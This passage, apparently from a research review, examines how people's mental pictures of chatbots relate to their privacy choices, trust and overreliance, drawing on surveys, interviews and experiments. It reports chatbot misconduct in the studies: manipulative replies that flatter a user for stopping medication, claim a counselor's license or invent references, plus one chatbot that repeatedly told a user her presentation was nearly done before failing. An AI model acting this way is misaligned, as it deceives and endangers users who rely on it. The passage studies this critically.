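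Cheng and colleagues confirmed that their participants matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, and called the sample nationally representative. But matching on those characteristics would not have closed the gaps that Pauketat and colleagues found, so the study's figures are less reliable than these checks suggest. Nobody has asked the metaphor question in both kinds of sample, so the direction of any error is unknown. Comparisons within the study, such as between people who wrote "god" and people who wrote "thief", are probably more reliable than the percentages.

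Enock and Margetts' UK sample appears to overrepresent people who have used a language model. In their sample 92.7% had done so, compared with 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026 in two other surveys of the UK public that they cite. They acknowledge that people on Prolific are probably more comfortable online than the general population. Their figures on how human-like chatbots feel come only from weekly users, which reduces the effect of this bias, but weekly users on Prolific may still differ from other weekly users.

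The Ipsos sample also came from online panels that people choose to join, so it isn't a fully reliable benchmark either. The National AI Opinion Monitor, whose third wave ran in July 2026, draws on volunteers too. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the monitor's researchers weight for internet use as well as the usual characteristics, which should reduce the most obvious bias. Rainie's 500 users came from a panel that recruits at random, but the margin of error is ±5.1 points.

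### Heavy users and trust

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used tools like ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to them. The Prolific comparison also complicates this finding, because Prolific's participants had much more experience with AI than the public but were less likely to believe in sentient AI. The two results can both be true, since frequent users within a group may be more impressed by the chatbot than occasional ones, even if the whole group is more skeptical than the public for other reasons. Finding a chatbot lifelike may also lead people to use it more.

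How often people use chatbots complicates any survey that tries to link their picture of a chatbot to their trust in it. Enock and Margetts found that frequency of use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds of trusting a chatbot's information were 3.3 to 4.5 times higher among weekly users than among everyone else, depending on the topic. Their analysis of trust included age, gender, education and politics, but not how human-like people found the chatbot. Rainie found that 82% of those who regularly talk aloud with a model said it acts at least a little like it understands them, against 53% of users who never talk aloud with one. The regular talkers were also more likely to be happy with its accuracy (75% against 56%). But 84% of them used a model at least several times a week, compared with 33% of the others, so feeling understood may have had nothing to do with their satisfaction.

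Rainie also reports that 23% of the 500 users said they had at least sometimes made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on wrong information from a model. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring overreliance, but it leaves out anyone who never discovered their mistake. Rainie does not report whether the users who described such mistakes were the same ones who thought the model was smarter than they were.

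## Interviews: how users explain chatbots and what they do as a result

A survey can record what someone thinks a chatbot is and whether a wrong answer ever misled them, but an interviewer can also ask how one led to the other. Some researchers ask people to draw what happens to their words after they press "send", then go through their real chatbot conversations with them and ask why they typed one detail and left out another. These interviews take an hour or more per person, so many of the studies have only about 20 participants.

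### Magic, search and "stochastic parrots"

In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 18 ChatGPT users and one user of Bing's chatbot for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). The researchers asked each participant to bring at least three of their own conversations and to draw how the chatbot handled what they typed. They sorted 18 of the 19 participants into three groups by how they thought the chatbot produced a reply.

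Four people gave what the researchers called the "magic" account, in which a message goes in and a reply comes out. One woman said ChatGPT was a black box to her and she had never thought about it before. This differs from the oracle view, because someone can have no idea how ChatGPT works without thinking it knows everything.

Eight people described a "super searcher", which picks out keywords and looks them up on the internet or in a database, as a search engine would, then combines what it finds. Some added parts of other pictures. One man imagined rules that match keywords to databases, and the Bing user assumed human workers helped produce the replies.

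The last six described a "stochastic parrot", a phrase critics use for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. They said a single trained model generates each word in turn, based on the user's message and the words so far. This explanation is roughly correct, and it differs from the autocomplete view, as does the next-word answer in Searchlight's survey.

All six had technical backgrounds, but so did two people who gave the "magic" account and one who gave the "super searcher" account. If background made no difference, the chance of all six being technical would be about 1 in 220. Even this small study is therefore decent evidence of a link between background and how people explain chatbots, though people who know the vocabulary may also get more credit for understanding.

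The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common each account is. Super searchers made up 44% of the 18 people classified, but a random sample of that size could produce that figure if the true share were anywhere from about 25% to 66%. The sample also wasn't random, since the researchers recruited through Prolific and their own social networks and selected for variety. The figure's closeness to the 45% of Americans who chose database lookup in Searchlight's survey may therefore be a coincidence.

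Zhang and colleagues also asked what the company does with what users type. Eight participants thought it uses their input as a quality indicator, to judge whether a reply satisfied them. Ten thought their input becomes training data and can influence the model's later replies, though two of them thought this applied only to replies they themselves would receive. The quality-indicator account resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it leaves out the risk that a model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to a stranger. One woman who held this account could not see how the zip code in her prompt could affect a future reply.

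### Whether the account changes what people share

Zhang and colleagues list which participants gave which answers, so readers can line up each account with what people said they did.

| Account of how replies arise | People | Thought their input became training data | Treated the chatbot as a friend or therapist | Removed, changed or withheld details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
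| Super searcher | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Stochastic parrot | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

People with the magic account seem less careful than the rest, but with groups this small, a gap at least that large would come up by chance about one time in five.

Participants with different beliefs about how their data was used were about equally careful with it, although these beliefs ought to matter more for privacy than beliefs about how replies are generated. Eight of the ten who thought their input became training data protected details in some way, as did seven of the eight who thought it was only a quality indicator. Participants also had other reasons for caution. One woman withheld her birth date because it could help someone reset her passwords, another worried that human reviewers could track her, and a third could not share her employer's data under company policy.

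The training-data account seems to have mattered for one worry, that a model might memorize what users type. Only three people raised this before the interviewers did, and all three held that account. Two of them had changed their behavior because of the worry. A woman who wrote short stories hesitated to ask ChatGPT to review them, in case it passed her work on to others. A man with an unpublished research paper pasted in only a few sentences at a time. His caution came as much from a bad experience as from the training-data account, because the coding assistant Copilot had once filled in a classmate's school ID when he typed the classmate's name into a program.

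Explaining the risk had a modest effect. When the interviewers described memorization to the other 16, most remained unconcerned, often because they believed they had shared nothing sensitive. Four became more worried, and three of those said they might share less in future. The researchers did not later check whether they did.

The product's design hindered even people who wanted to protect themselves. Most had not heard that they could stop OpenAI from training on their conversations. At the time, the easy-to-find setting also turned off chat history, which several participants would not give up. A separate form let users opt out of training and keep their history, but nobody found it. In Lee and See's sequence, this is one of the later steps at which a belief can fail to become a behavior.

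The study may understate how much people disclose, because participants chose which conversations to show and could black out anything in them. One person who had qualified also dropped out over concerns about sharing sensitive data.

### Confiding in a chatbot

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had used general-purpose chatbots to discuss their mental health. Seven believed that health-privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American law that binds doctors and insurers, covered their conversations, but HIPAA does not cover most such conversations.

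Different pictures of the chatbot led them to this mistake. One man reasoned that since the chatbot had a database of research, it should have the laws in there too. A woman compared ChatGPT to a therapist and assumed that the terms she had clicked through included the confidentiality papers she used to sign.

Two men who expected chatbots to follow the laws that bind counselors behaved in opposite ways. The man with the database theory called privacy concerns "irrelevant" and took no precautions. The other used an ad blocker and a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from, to limit how much of his information leaked out.

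It is no easier to link seeing a chatbot as a person to how much users disclose. In Section 1, the woman with the sore knee was expected to confide more if she saw the chatbot as a person, and a Bing user in Zhang and colleagues' study fits that prediction. He told the chatbot that he missed his dead brother, and when it asked for more, he shared a lot of his memories. "He wanted to know everything," the user said of the chatbot. But a woman in the mental-health study felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and would not judge her. A researcher could not tell from the amount each of them disclosed which one saw the chatbot as a person.

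Ten of the 21 participants disguised or withheld details, or used technical protections. A woman aged 65 to 74 asked for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book and then talked about her own troubles through the character. The other eleven took no precautions. Some trusted the company, and five thought protecting themselves was pointless. One woman kept telling ChatGPT things even though she assumed that whoever was behind it probably sold everything she told it and used the information to influence what she bought. Seven of the eleven saw a possible harm but put immediate relief first, and about half of all the participants said they could not afford or otherwise get professional help. A more accurate picture of the chatbot might have changed very little for them.

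One man who had talked to a chatbot about his weight assumed that the company stored what he said. He took comfort in thinking that anyone who broke in would be disappointed, because his life was "nothing special". His reasoning closely matches a folk model that Wash found among home computer users, in which hackers only target the rich and important.

### Memory and links

Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked 18 people in China how they thought a chatbot's memory worked (*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, 2025).

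Some users thought a chatbot remembers things only within one conversation, so they opened a new chat when the model got stuck on a bad instruction. This can be sensible, since a new chat starts with a fresh context. But it is a poor way to protect a secret, because a product with saved memories may carry the secret over.

Others thought the model remembered by being retrained on their conversations. They tended to worry more about privacy, because they imagined the model might permanently absorb a private detail and repeat it to other users. A more technical group pictured the model summarizing a conversation and storing the important points separately, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Many participants admitted they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. All 18 participants were aged 19 to 27, so the study can't show how older users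 think about memory.

Links to web pages raise a similar problem, because users have to decide whether the reply matches the source. *Where Information Comes From*, a report by the news and technology research organization CNTI, describes interviews in the United States and India in which people shared their screens while using chatbots. They often spoke of a chatbot as having "read" and "understood" the pages it cited. Most therefore assumed that the reply reflected those pages, looked over the site names, and rarely opened the pages. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

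This also complicates the two-medicines example's prediction that a user with the search-engine view would be the most likely to open the links. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", and CNTI's interviewees generally took the presence of sources as a guarantee. If these interviewees are typical, links may give that user a reason not to check. It is fair to say that the chatbot "reads" a page, but it can still misreport what the page says.

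Interviewees checked answers when these contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. They most often checked by asking a second chatbot. CNTI gives no percentages, explaining that interviews like these cannot show how common a behavior is.

### Manipulation, blame and hidden instructions

How people explain a chatbot also affects whom they hold responsible when it misleads them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 mostly young people 11 short conversations, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one, without telling them which was which. In one, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulates them, and the neutral one urges them to talk to a healthcare provider.

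Participants in a study by Shi and colleagues spotted some kinds of manipulation more easily than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, and 29 objected when it claimed to be a licensed counselor, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. One participant found the chatbot's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming", then felt deceived after reading a neutral reply. The paper reports that participants recognized 310 of 374 manipulative replies, or about nine per person, but it also reports an average of 7.5 per person. The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer defined it.

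Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI had no clear relation to how much manipulation they spotted. Past experience seemed to help more. One woman recognized invented references as a trick because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match its claims. In 57 of the 310 cases, participants spotted the manipulation but preferred the reply anyway, because it was comforting, convenient or fun.

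Participants blamed different parties in different scenarios. For the fake counselor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For the invented references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. The same 34 people judged both cases, so at least 11 of those who blamed the company for the counselor did not blame it, or did not blame it alone, for the references. Perhaps they saw a false license number as somebody's decision and a made-up reference as a malfunction. One participant attributed a manipulative reply to "the LLM's nature to respond to input", which treats the behavior as a property of the model rather than any particular person's doing.

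Sometimes, however, a chatbot's behavior does result from instructions that a person wrote. These standing instructions, called system prompts, take priority over what users type, and most companies keep them secret. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which xAI attributed to unauthorized changes in its system prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) warn in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that users who cannot see these instructions may mistake their effects for fixed traits of the model. The program view is wrong about who writes the replies, but a user who held it would at least suspect that somebody had changed the instructions.

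Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts. The vast majority wanted companies to be open about them. Respondents' priorities for the prompts included privacy and freedom from bias, and how much control they wanted depended on the aspect of the chatbot's behavior. The survey covered preferences, so it does not show how people had explained a chatbot's behavior before the researchers told them about system prompts.

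### One person, several pictures

It would be easier to predict behavior if each user had one picture of a chatbot. The interviews contain many people who had more than one:

- A man in Zhang and colleagues' study drew ChatGPT as a system that turns text into vectors and makes predictions. He also said that training it on the "wild things" he typed to test it would "make the AI go insane".
- The Bing user who spoke of "he" and "him" had described a live keyword search with human helpers.
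- One of the people who knew that ChatGPT generates words in sequence also treated it as a friend or therapist.
- A participant in the memory study explained that the system just stacks earlier text onto each new question, then said that a chatbot with memory would be like someone who knows you and would bring "a sense of closeness".
- One of Shi and colleagues' participants accused a model of "hallucinating", a technical term, and in the same breath of making things up "to look authoritative", which is a motive.

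Some of these remarks are surely figures of speech, and may be what Shevlin calls ironic attributions. Interviewers did not usually ask whether people meant them literally. The Bing user's remarks are harder to read as figures of speech, because he described the chatbot as an interested listener and also treated it as one.

People may end up with a mixture of ideas about chatbots because they form them in several ways, and the results need not agree. In focus groups, Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) found that laypeople interpret terms such as "machine learning", draw conclusions from their own chats, and compare chatbots to familiar objects. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), a fifth-grade girl said that AI can figure things out "because ChatGPT can generate an answer". She inferred a mind from the output alone, as adults also do. Other children in that study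 thought that AI reasons inductively, from examples, or deductively, from rules.

Many people don't have much of a theory of how chatbots work. *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ganguly, Garika and Johri, 2026) analyzed diagrams by 64 undergraduates in a course on technology ethics. The students mostly knew the names of tools and their uses. They showed much less knowledge of how the technology works or when to avoid it.

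Unexpected output can change how someone pictures a chatbot. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, studied reactions to nonsensical output. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but then seemed like an alien, or like a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. According to the summary of their work in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the reaction depended on experience. Computer scientists and heavy users called the nonsense an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had done it of its own accord and were frightened. A questionnaire given before the nonsense appeared could have missed this difference.

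People's pictures of chatbots also vary by product. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with both ChatGPT, which used an Expedia add-on, and Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. The participants then drew where their data went. Their drawings for ChatGPT were simpler and more alike. They also trusted ChatGPT more, although people usually trust a single company more than one that brings in outsiders. Some participants saw the chatbot as a representative of its parent company, so their existing opinions of Google could explain part of the difference in trust.

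These findings weaken any claim that a single mental model predicts a user's behavior. If a man thinks of ChatGPT as both a statistical program and a friend, a researcher can explain his caution by the first picture and his confessions by the second, and nothing he does could prove the explanation wrong. To make a real prediction, the researcher has to specify beforehand which picture the man will use, in which product and for which task. In these interviews, narrow beliefs explained behavior much better than broad labels such as "super searcher". The belief that a new chat clears the context explains why people open one, and the belief that a model may repeat their stories explains why a writer holds them back.

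The same picture of a chatbot can also lead people to different decisions, because they compare the chatbot with themselves. In *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of heavy users, one man saw language models as average decision-makers. He let them guide his social decisions because he thought his own social understanding was below average.

### When errors don't change anything

The largest interview study also raises doubt about whether people's beliefs about chatbots drive how they use them at all. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore through video diaries and two-hour interviews in their homes and offices. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

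A business owner, given the name Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in larger ways, including in leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, asked a question about investing and got a made-up figure. He scolded the chatbot as one would a person, demanding to know how it would make sure this didn't happen again, and it answered with a fire emoji. He told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," but the mistake had not made him more cautious.

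Beacock and colleagues conclude that these users judged the chatbot more by what it did for them than by how reliable it was. But they recruited only daily chatbot users, which excluded anyone who had quit because of a bad error. The study can therefore show that some people keep using a chatbot after it fails, but not that most do.

They also connect how people used chatbots to how stable their lives were. Angela, who worked several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot her nutritionist, her advisor and her "big sister". Nathan, a teacher with a close circle of friends, called it a tool and used it for lesson plans and emails. Angela may have confided in her chatbot because she needed someone to talk to, and started calling it a sister afterwards. That is at least as plausible as the explanation that she confided in it because she saw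 it as a sister, and that Nathan didn't because he saw it as a tool.

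## Experiments on who trusts and follows a chatbot

Angela confided in her chatbot and called it a sister, but her interviews could not show which came first. Experiments get closer to an answer because researchers can ask people what they believe about a chatbot and then count how often they follow it. If participants already hold those beliefs, the results show which beliefs go with reliance, but not which causes the other. Some researchers therefore randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. Any difference between the groups then comes from the chatbot's design or from chance, but the design may have affected people without changing how they picture the system.

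### Forty questions about countries

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, is the most direct test of whether the person view makes people follow a chatbot. In July and August 2024, they asked 410 American adults 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After answering, participants saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. Each participant was actually shown the answers of one of ten people who had answered the questions earlier. These answers were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers.

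Before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental abilities. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The advice contradicted the participant's answer on 39% of the questions, and participants switched to the advised answer in 58% of those cases. Each question had two possible answers, so either the participant or the advice was right in every disagreement. Because the advice was no more accurate than the participants, it was right in about half of the disagreements. About half of the switches therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and accuracy was 63% both before and after the advice.

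People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed it more, with about 3 percentage points more switching for each extra 10 points of rated intelligence. People who attributed more experience to it followed it slightly less. This second result was borderline on the usual significance test (p = 0.042), but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, supported it more firmly.

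Belief in consciousness had a weak negative correlation with switching (−0.10), too weak to distinguish from no correlation. The data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. A survey that asked only about trust would have wrongly suggested that these people depend on the chatbot more.

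People who reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general switched more often (0.41), and trust in its advice on this task predicted switching better (0.58). The general question may have made some people think of uses other than looking up facts, such as personal advice, where a chatbot that seems to have feelings might appeal to them more.

This experiment therefore supports only part of the claim that the person view causes overtrust. People who saw ChatGPT as something that knows and reasons were more likely to follow it, but seeing it as something that feels had no such link and may have put people off. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased. In earlier experiments, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. A voice can make a car seem both cleverer and more alive, so these experiments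 can't show which impression mattered.

The experiment has limits. Feelings don't help in comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany, and the researchers expect that they could matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was poor. They followed it slightly more in the second half of the task (60%) than in the first (57%). The real ChatGPT would probably have done much better on these questions, so it was reasonable for people who believed the advice came from ChatGPT to switch their answers.

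Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika were the most inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT, and they followed the advice less than others did. How often people used general chatbots had no clear relation to their consciousness ratings or to whether they followed the advice. By contrast, in Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey, frequent users of tools like ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to them.

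### Conversation and warmth

Giving a chatbot a more human manner can still raise trust. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false reply. One reply claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). Participants who got highly conversational replies found the false information more credible than those who got plainer ones.

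Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. The conversational replies made people less likely to assume this, and people who assumed it less were more trusting. This appears at first to contradict the country experiment, because a chatbot that seemed less like a machine gained trust.

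The researchers assigned the conversational style at random, so the style probably raised trust. The evidence that it did so by suppressing the machine heuristic is weaker, because they did not randomize whether people applied that heuristic. A conversational reply can also seem more intelligent because it appears to address the person's exact question. Participants rated the reply but did not have to act on it, so the study measured an attitude. In the country experiment, belief in consciousness also went with more stated trust, but not with more reliance.

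The researchers also varied whether and how people could check the reply. One group had no option to check, one saw a small warning icon, one could click a button to verify the information, and one had to click it before going on. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it, but they may have been suspicious already, so the group that had to click is a fairer test of whether checking itself makes people more skeptical.

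*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects what people do with its answers. Each of 199 participants got six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer displayed beside each one. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

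When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9. Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked the answer.

Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth had this effect when the chatbot was wrong, but the result was nearly the same when it was right. The odds of agreeing with a correct answer were 1.9 times as high with the warm chatbot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If warmth has an effect, it probably makes people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the result for all answers combined also missed significance. The two chatbots may have been too alike for a clear test, since participants rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

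The surveys found that people who choose warm metaphors for AI also report more trust in it, but that correlation is not evidence that adding emojis to a chatbot would make them follow it.

### Chatbots and web search

Other experiments compare people who use a chatbot with people who search the web. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 online workers in spring 2023 to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five rounds, participants picked whichever of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. They used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The last round always included the Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, while the task required the figure with the seats folded.

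| Result | AI tool | Search engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Right choice in the first four rounds | 95% | 92% |
| Right choice in the last round | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

In the last round, all 51 people with the AI tool made choices that matched the information it gave them. Twenty-seven got wrong information and chose the wrong car, and 24 got accurate information and chose the right one. The 47% is therefore the share of people who got accurate information from the tool. Nobody who got a wrong answer questioned it. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

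Most participants who went wrong after a single query had pasted in the whole question, while those who put it in their own words tended to get an accurate reply. The 11 people who sent at least four queries all got accurate information. Asking for one fact at a time, as many people do with a search engine, may have protected them. The same habit was a disadvantage in the two-medicines example, because typing only the drug names would leave out the woman's age and dose. Spatharioti and colleagues did not ask participants how they thought the tool worked, so the experiment can't show whether people who think of AI as a search engine ask this way.

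In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers used color to mark how uncertain the model was. They used an older model, GPT-3, because they could access its token probabilities. Numbers appeared in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only these red marks, and another also saw green marks on the more probable numbers. On the difficult choice, 26% of people were right without any marks, 53% with red marks only and 58% with both colors. Most of the improvement came from people who noticed a red number and asked again.

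The marks did not significantly change people's ratings of the tool's reliability, which averaged 4.1, 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. People relied on the tool more selectively but reported about the same trust in it.

People outside the laboratory can often use a chatbot and a search engine together. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) put both on one screen and asked 22 people four health questions each, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources. Participants chose which tool to use and thought aloud as they worked.

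Participants answered correctly in 77% of sessions in which they used only web search, 76% with only the chatbot and 47% with both. They mostly used both for the two hardest questions, whether antioxidants help with female infertility and whether traction helps with low back pain, so the lower figure doesn't show that combining the tools is harmful. According to the medical reviews the researchers used as their standard, neither treatment helps.

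Comparing the results question by question is fairer. On the two hard questions, people who used only web search were right in five or six of 11 sessions, and people who used both tools were right in five or six of 29. This gap favors web search but could be due to chance. Participants also chose their own tools, and eight of them turned to the chatbot after disappointing web searches, so some of the sessions with both tools were already going badly before participants used the chatbot.

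People became more confident on every question, including those they answered worse after searching. Before searching, 59% gave the right answer about traction, mostly by guessing, and their average confidence was 2.1 out of 7. Afterwards, only 14% were right, but average confidence had risen to 5.5. Unwarranted confidence is not limited to chatbots. Many of these people had used web search, and Mayerhofer and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary searching also made people more confident whether or not they were right.

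Participants checked answers less often when they had only the chatbot. In 17 chat-only sessions, only one participant sought confirmation. They asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim, and this led to the right answer. Another was bothered that the chatbot gave no sources, but then said, "I would actually trust 100%" what it told them. Several others accepted an answer because it sounded logical or was easier than reading web pages. This fits the rival explanation in the two-medicines example, that the woman takes the tablet because the answer arrived quickly, not because of any theory about the chatbot.

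### Who checks the answer

In the six-question experiment, whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sites and more likely to send the chatbot another message. Yazan and colleagues consider this overreliance, because people were then checking the chatbot's answers only by asking the chatbot.

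The researchers treat trust as something participants brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. A person who had just caught the chatbot making three mistakes might well report less trust, so the result could partly reflect the effect of checking on trust.

Visiting ordinary websites was almost unrelated to answering correctly. People who tended to consult other AI systems or AI search summaries were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting these sources as a way to verify answers. But the same people were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so something else about them, such as skill or effort, may explain their accuracy.

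One of the questions, which asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, also had a doubtful answer. The researchers counted 2009, in France, as correct, but concede that many sources support the chatbot's "wrong" answer, Estonia in 2000. Participants who agreed with the chatbot on this question were therefore not clearly overrelying on it.

Doubt does not always stop people from accepting a chatbot's errors either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly university students. The tasks were to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. Participants who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit whatever they pasted. Those who accepted more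 errors often copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's reply. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the error.

Liu and colleagues set time limits that made it hard to finish without the chatbot. They also told participants to use it and warned that those who did not follow the instructions or take the task seriously might be paid less. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what overreliance looks like than of how common it is.

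### Guessing where a chatbot will fail

Users can't check every answer, so they have to guess which ones need checking. After each of the six questions, participants rated how difficult the question was for the chatbot. These ratings were a better predictor of whether participants agreed with the chatbot's answer than their general trust was. Similarly, in the interviews, narrow beliefs explained more than broad labels.

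The table shows how several differences between participants related to their odds of choosing the right answer. Each figure is the number that multiplies those odds for a difference of one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between people or ratings. For example, a multiplier of 2 would turn an even chance into a two-in-three chance.

| Participant's rating or background | Odds of being right when the chatbot was right | Odds of being right when it was wrong |
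| --- | --- | --- |
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
| Thought the question was harder for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Felt more familiar with the subject | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| More familiar with terms about AI and chatbots | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 1.5 |

Skepticism about the chatbot's ability helped participants when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right, so they were not good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Feeling familiar with the subject also made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Participants rated each question's difficulty after answering it, so these ratings have the same weakness as the trust scores. Someone could have rated a question difficult because they had found a website that contradicted the chatbot.

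People may misjudge a chatbot because they expect its skills to go together as they do in a person. A colleague who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly tell which of two decimals is larger, but language models have sometimes solved the calculus problem and got the decimals wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalize from a model's success or failure on one question to how well it will do on another. They found that people generalize in consistent, predictable ways.

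They then compared these expectations with how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. When a model does well on impressive questions, people give it others, including some that it gets wrong, whereas they expect less of a weak model and give it less to do. One part of the person view, the assumption that a chatbot's abilities are arranged like a human's, could therefore cause overreliance even among users who don't believe the chatbot is conscious.

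The explanation that comes with an answer can mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right, and compared these judgments with the model's accuracy and internal confidence. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

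The wording gave these people poor clues, so even a user with a fairly accurate picture of how language models work could make the same mistake.

### Seeing AI as magic

People who see a chatbot as an oracle should be especially eager to use one, and one large set of studies partly supports this. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) combined data from several countries with six further studies. People who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, although respondents to four surveys had expected the reverse.

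People with less knowledge were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for the link. Tully and colleagues found that the link appeared for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, and changed for tasks that did not. A poem written by a machine may seem magical to someone who has no idea how a machine could write one.

Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain why those with less knowledge were more receptive. The oracle view combines two beliefs, that a chatbot is magical and that it knows everything. The finding on capability therefore suggests that only the belief in magic helped to explain the link.

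*Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), an American Marketing Association summary for marketers, warns that promoting AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. That may be true, but a study of receptivity to AI is not direct evidence for it, because people can be keen to try a chatbot and still doubt its answers.

In the six-question experiment, participants who knew more terms about AI were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, though they were no more likely to check it. Taken with Tully and colleagues' result, this could mean that the people keenest to use AI are also the worst at catching its mistakes. But the more knowledgeable participants already used chatbots more often, which seems to conflict with this interpretation. Their "literacy" score was also only their own rating of their familiarity with seven items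 about AI, and regular users would pick up the vocabulary. A better test would measure knowledge, the sense that AI is magical and the acceptance of wrong answers in the same people.

### The cost of ignoring right answers

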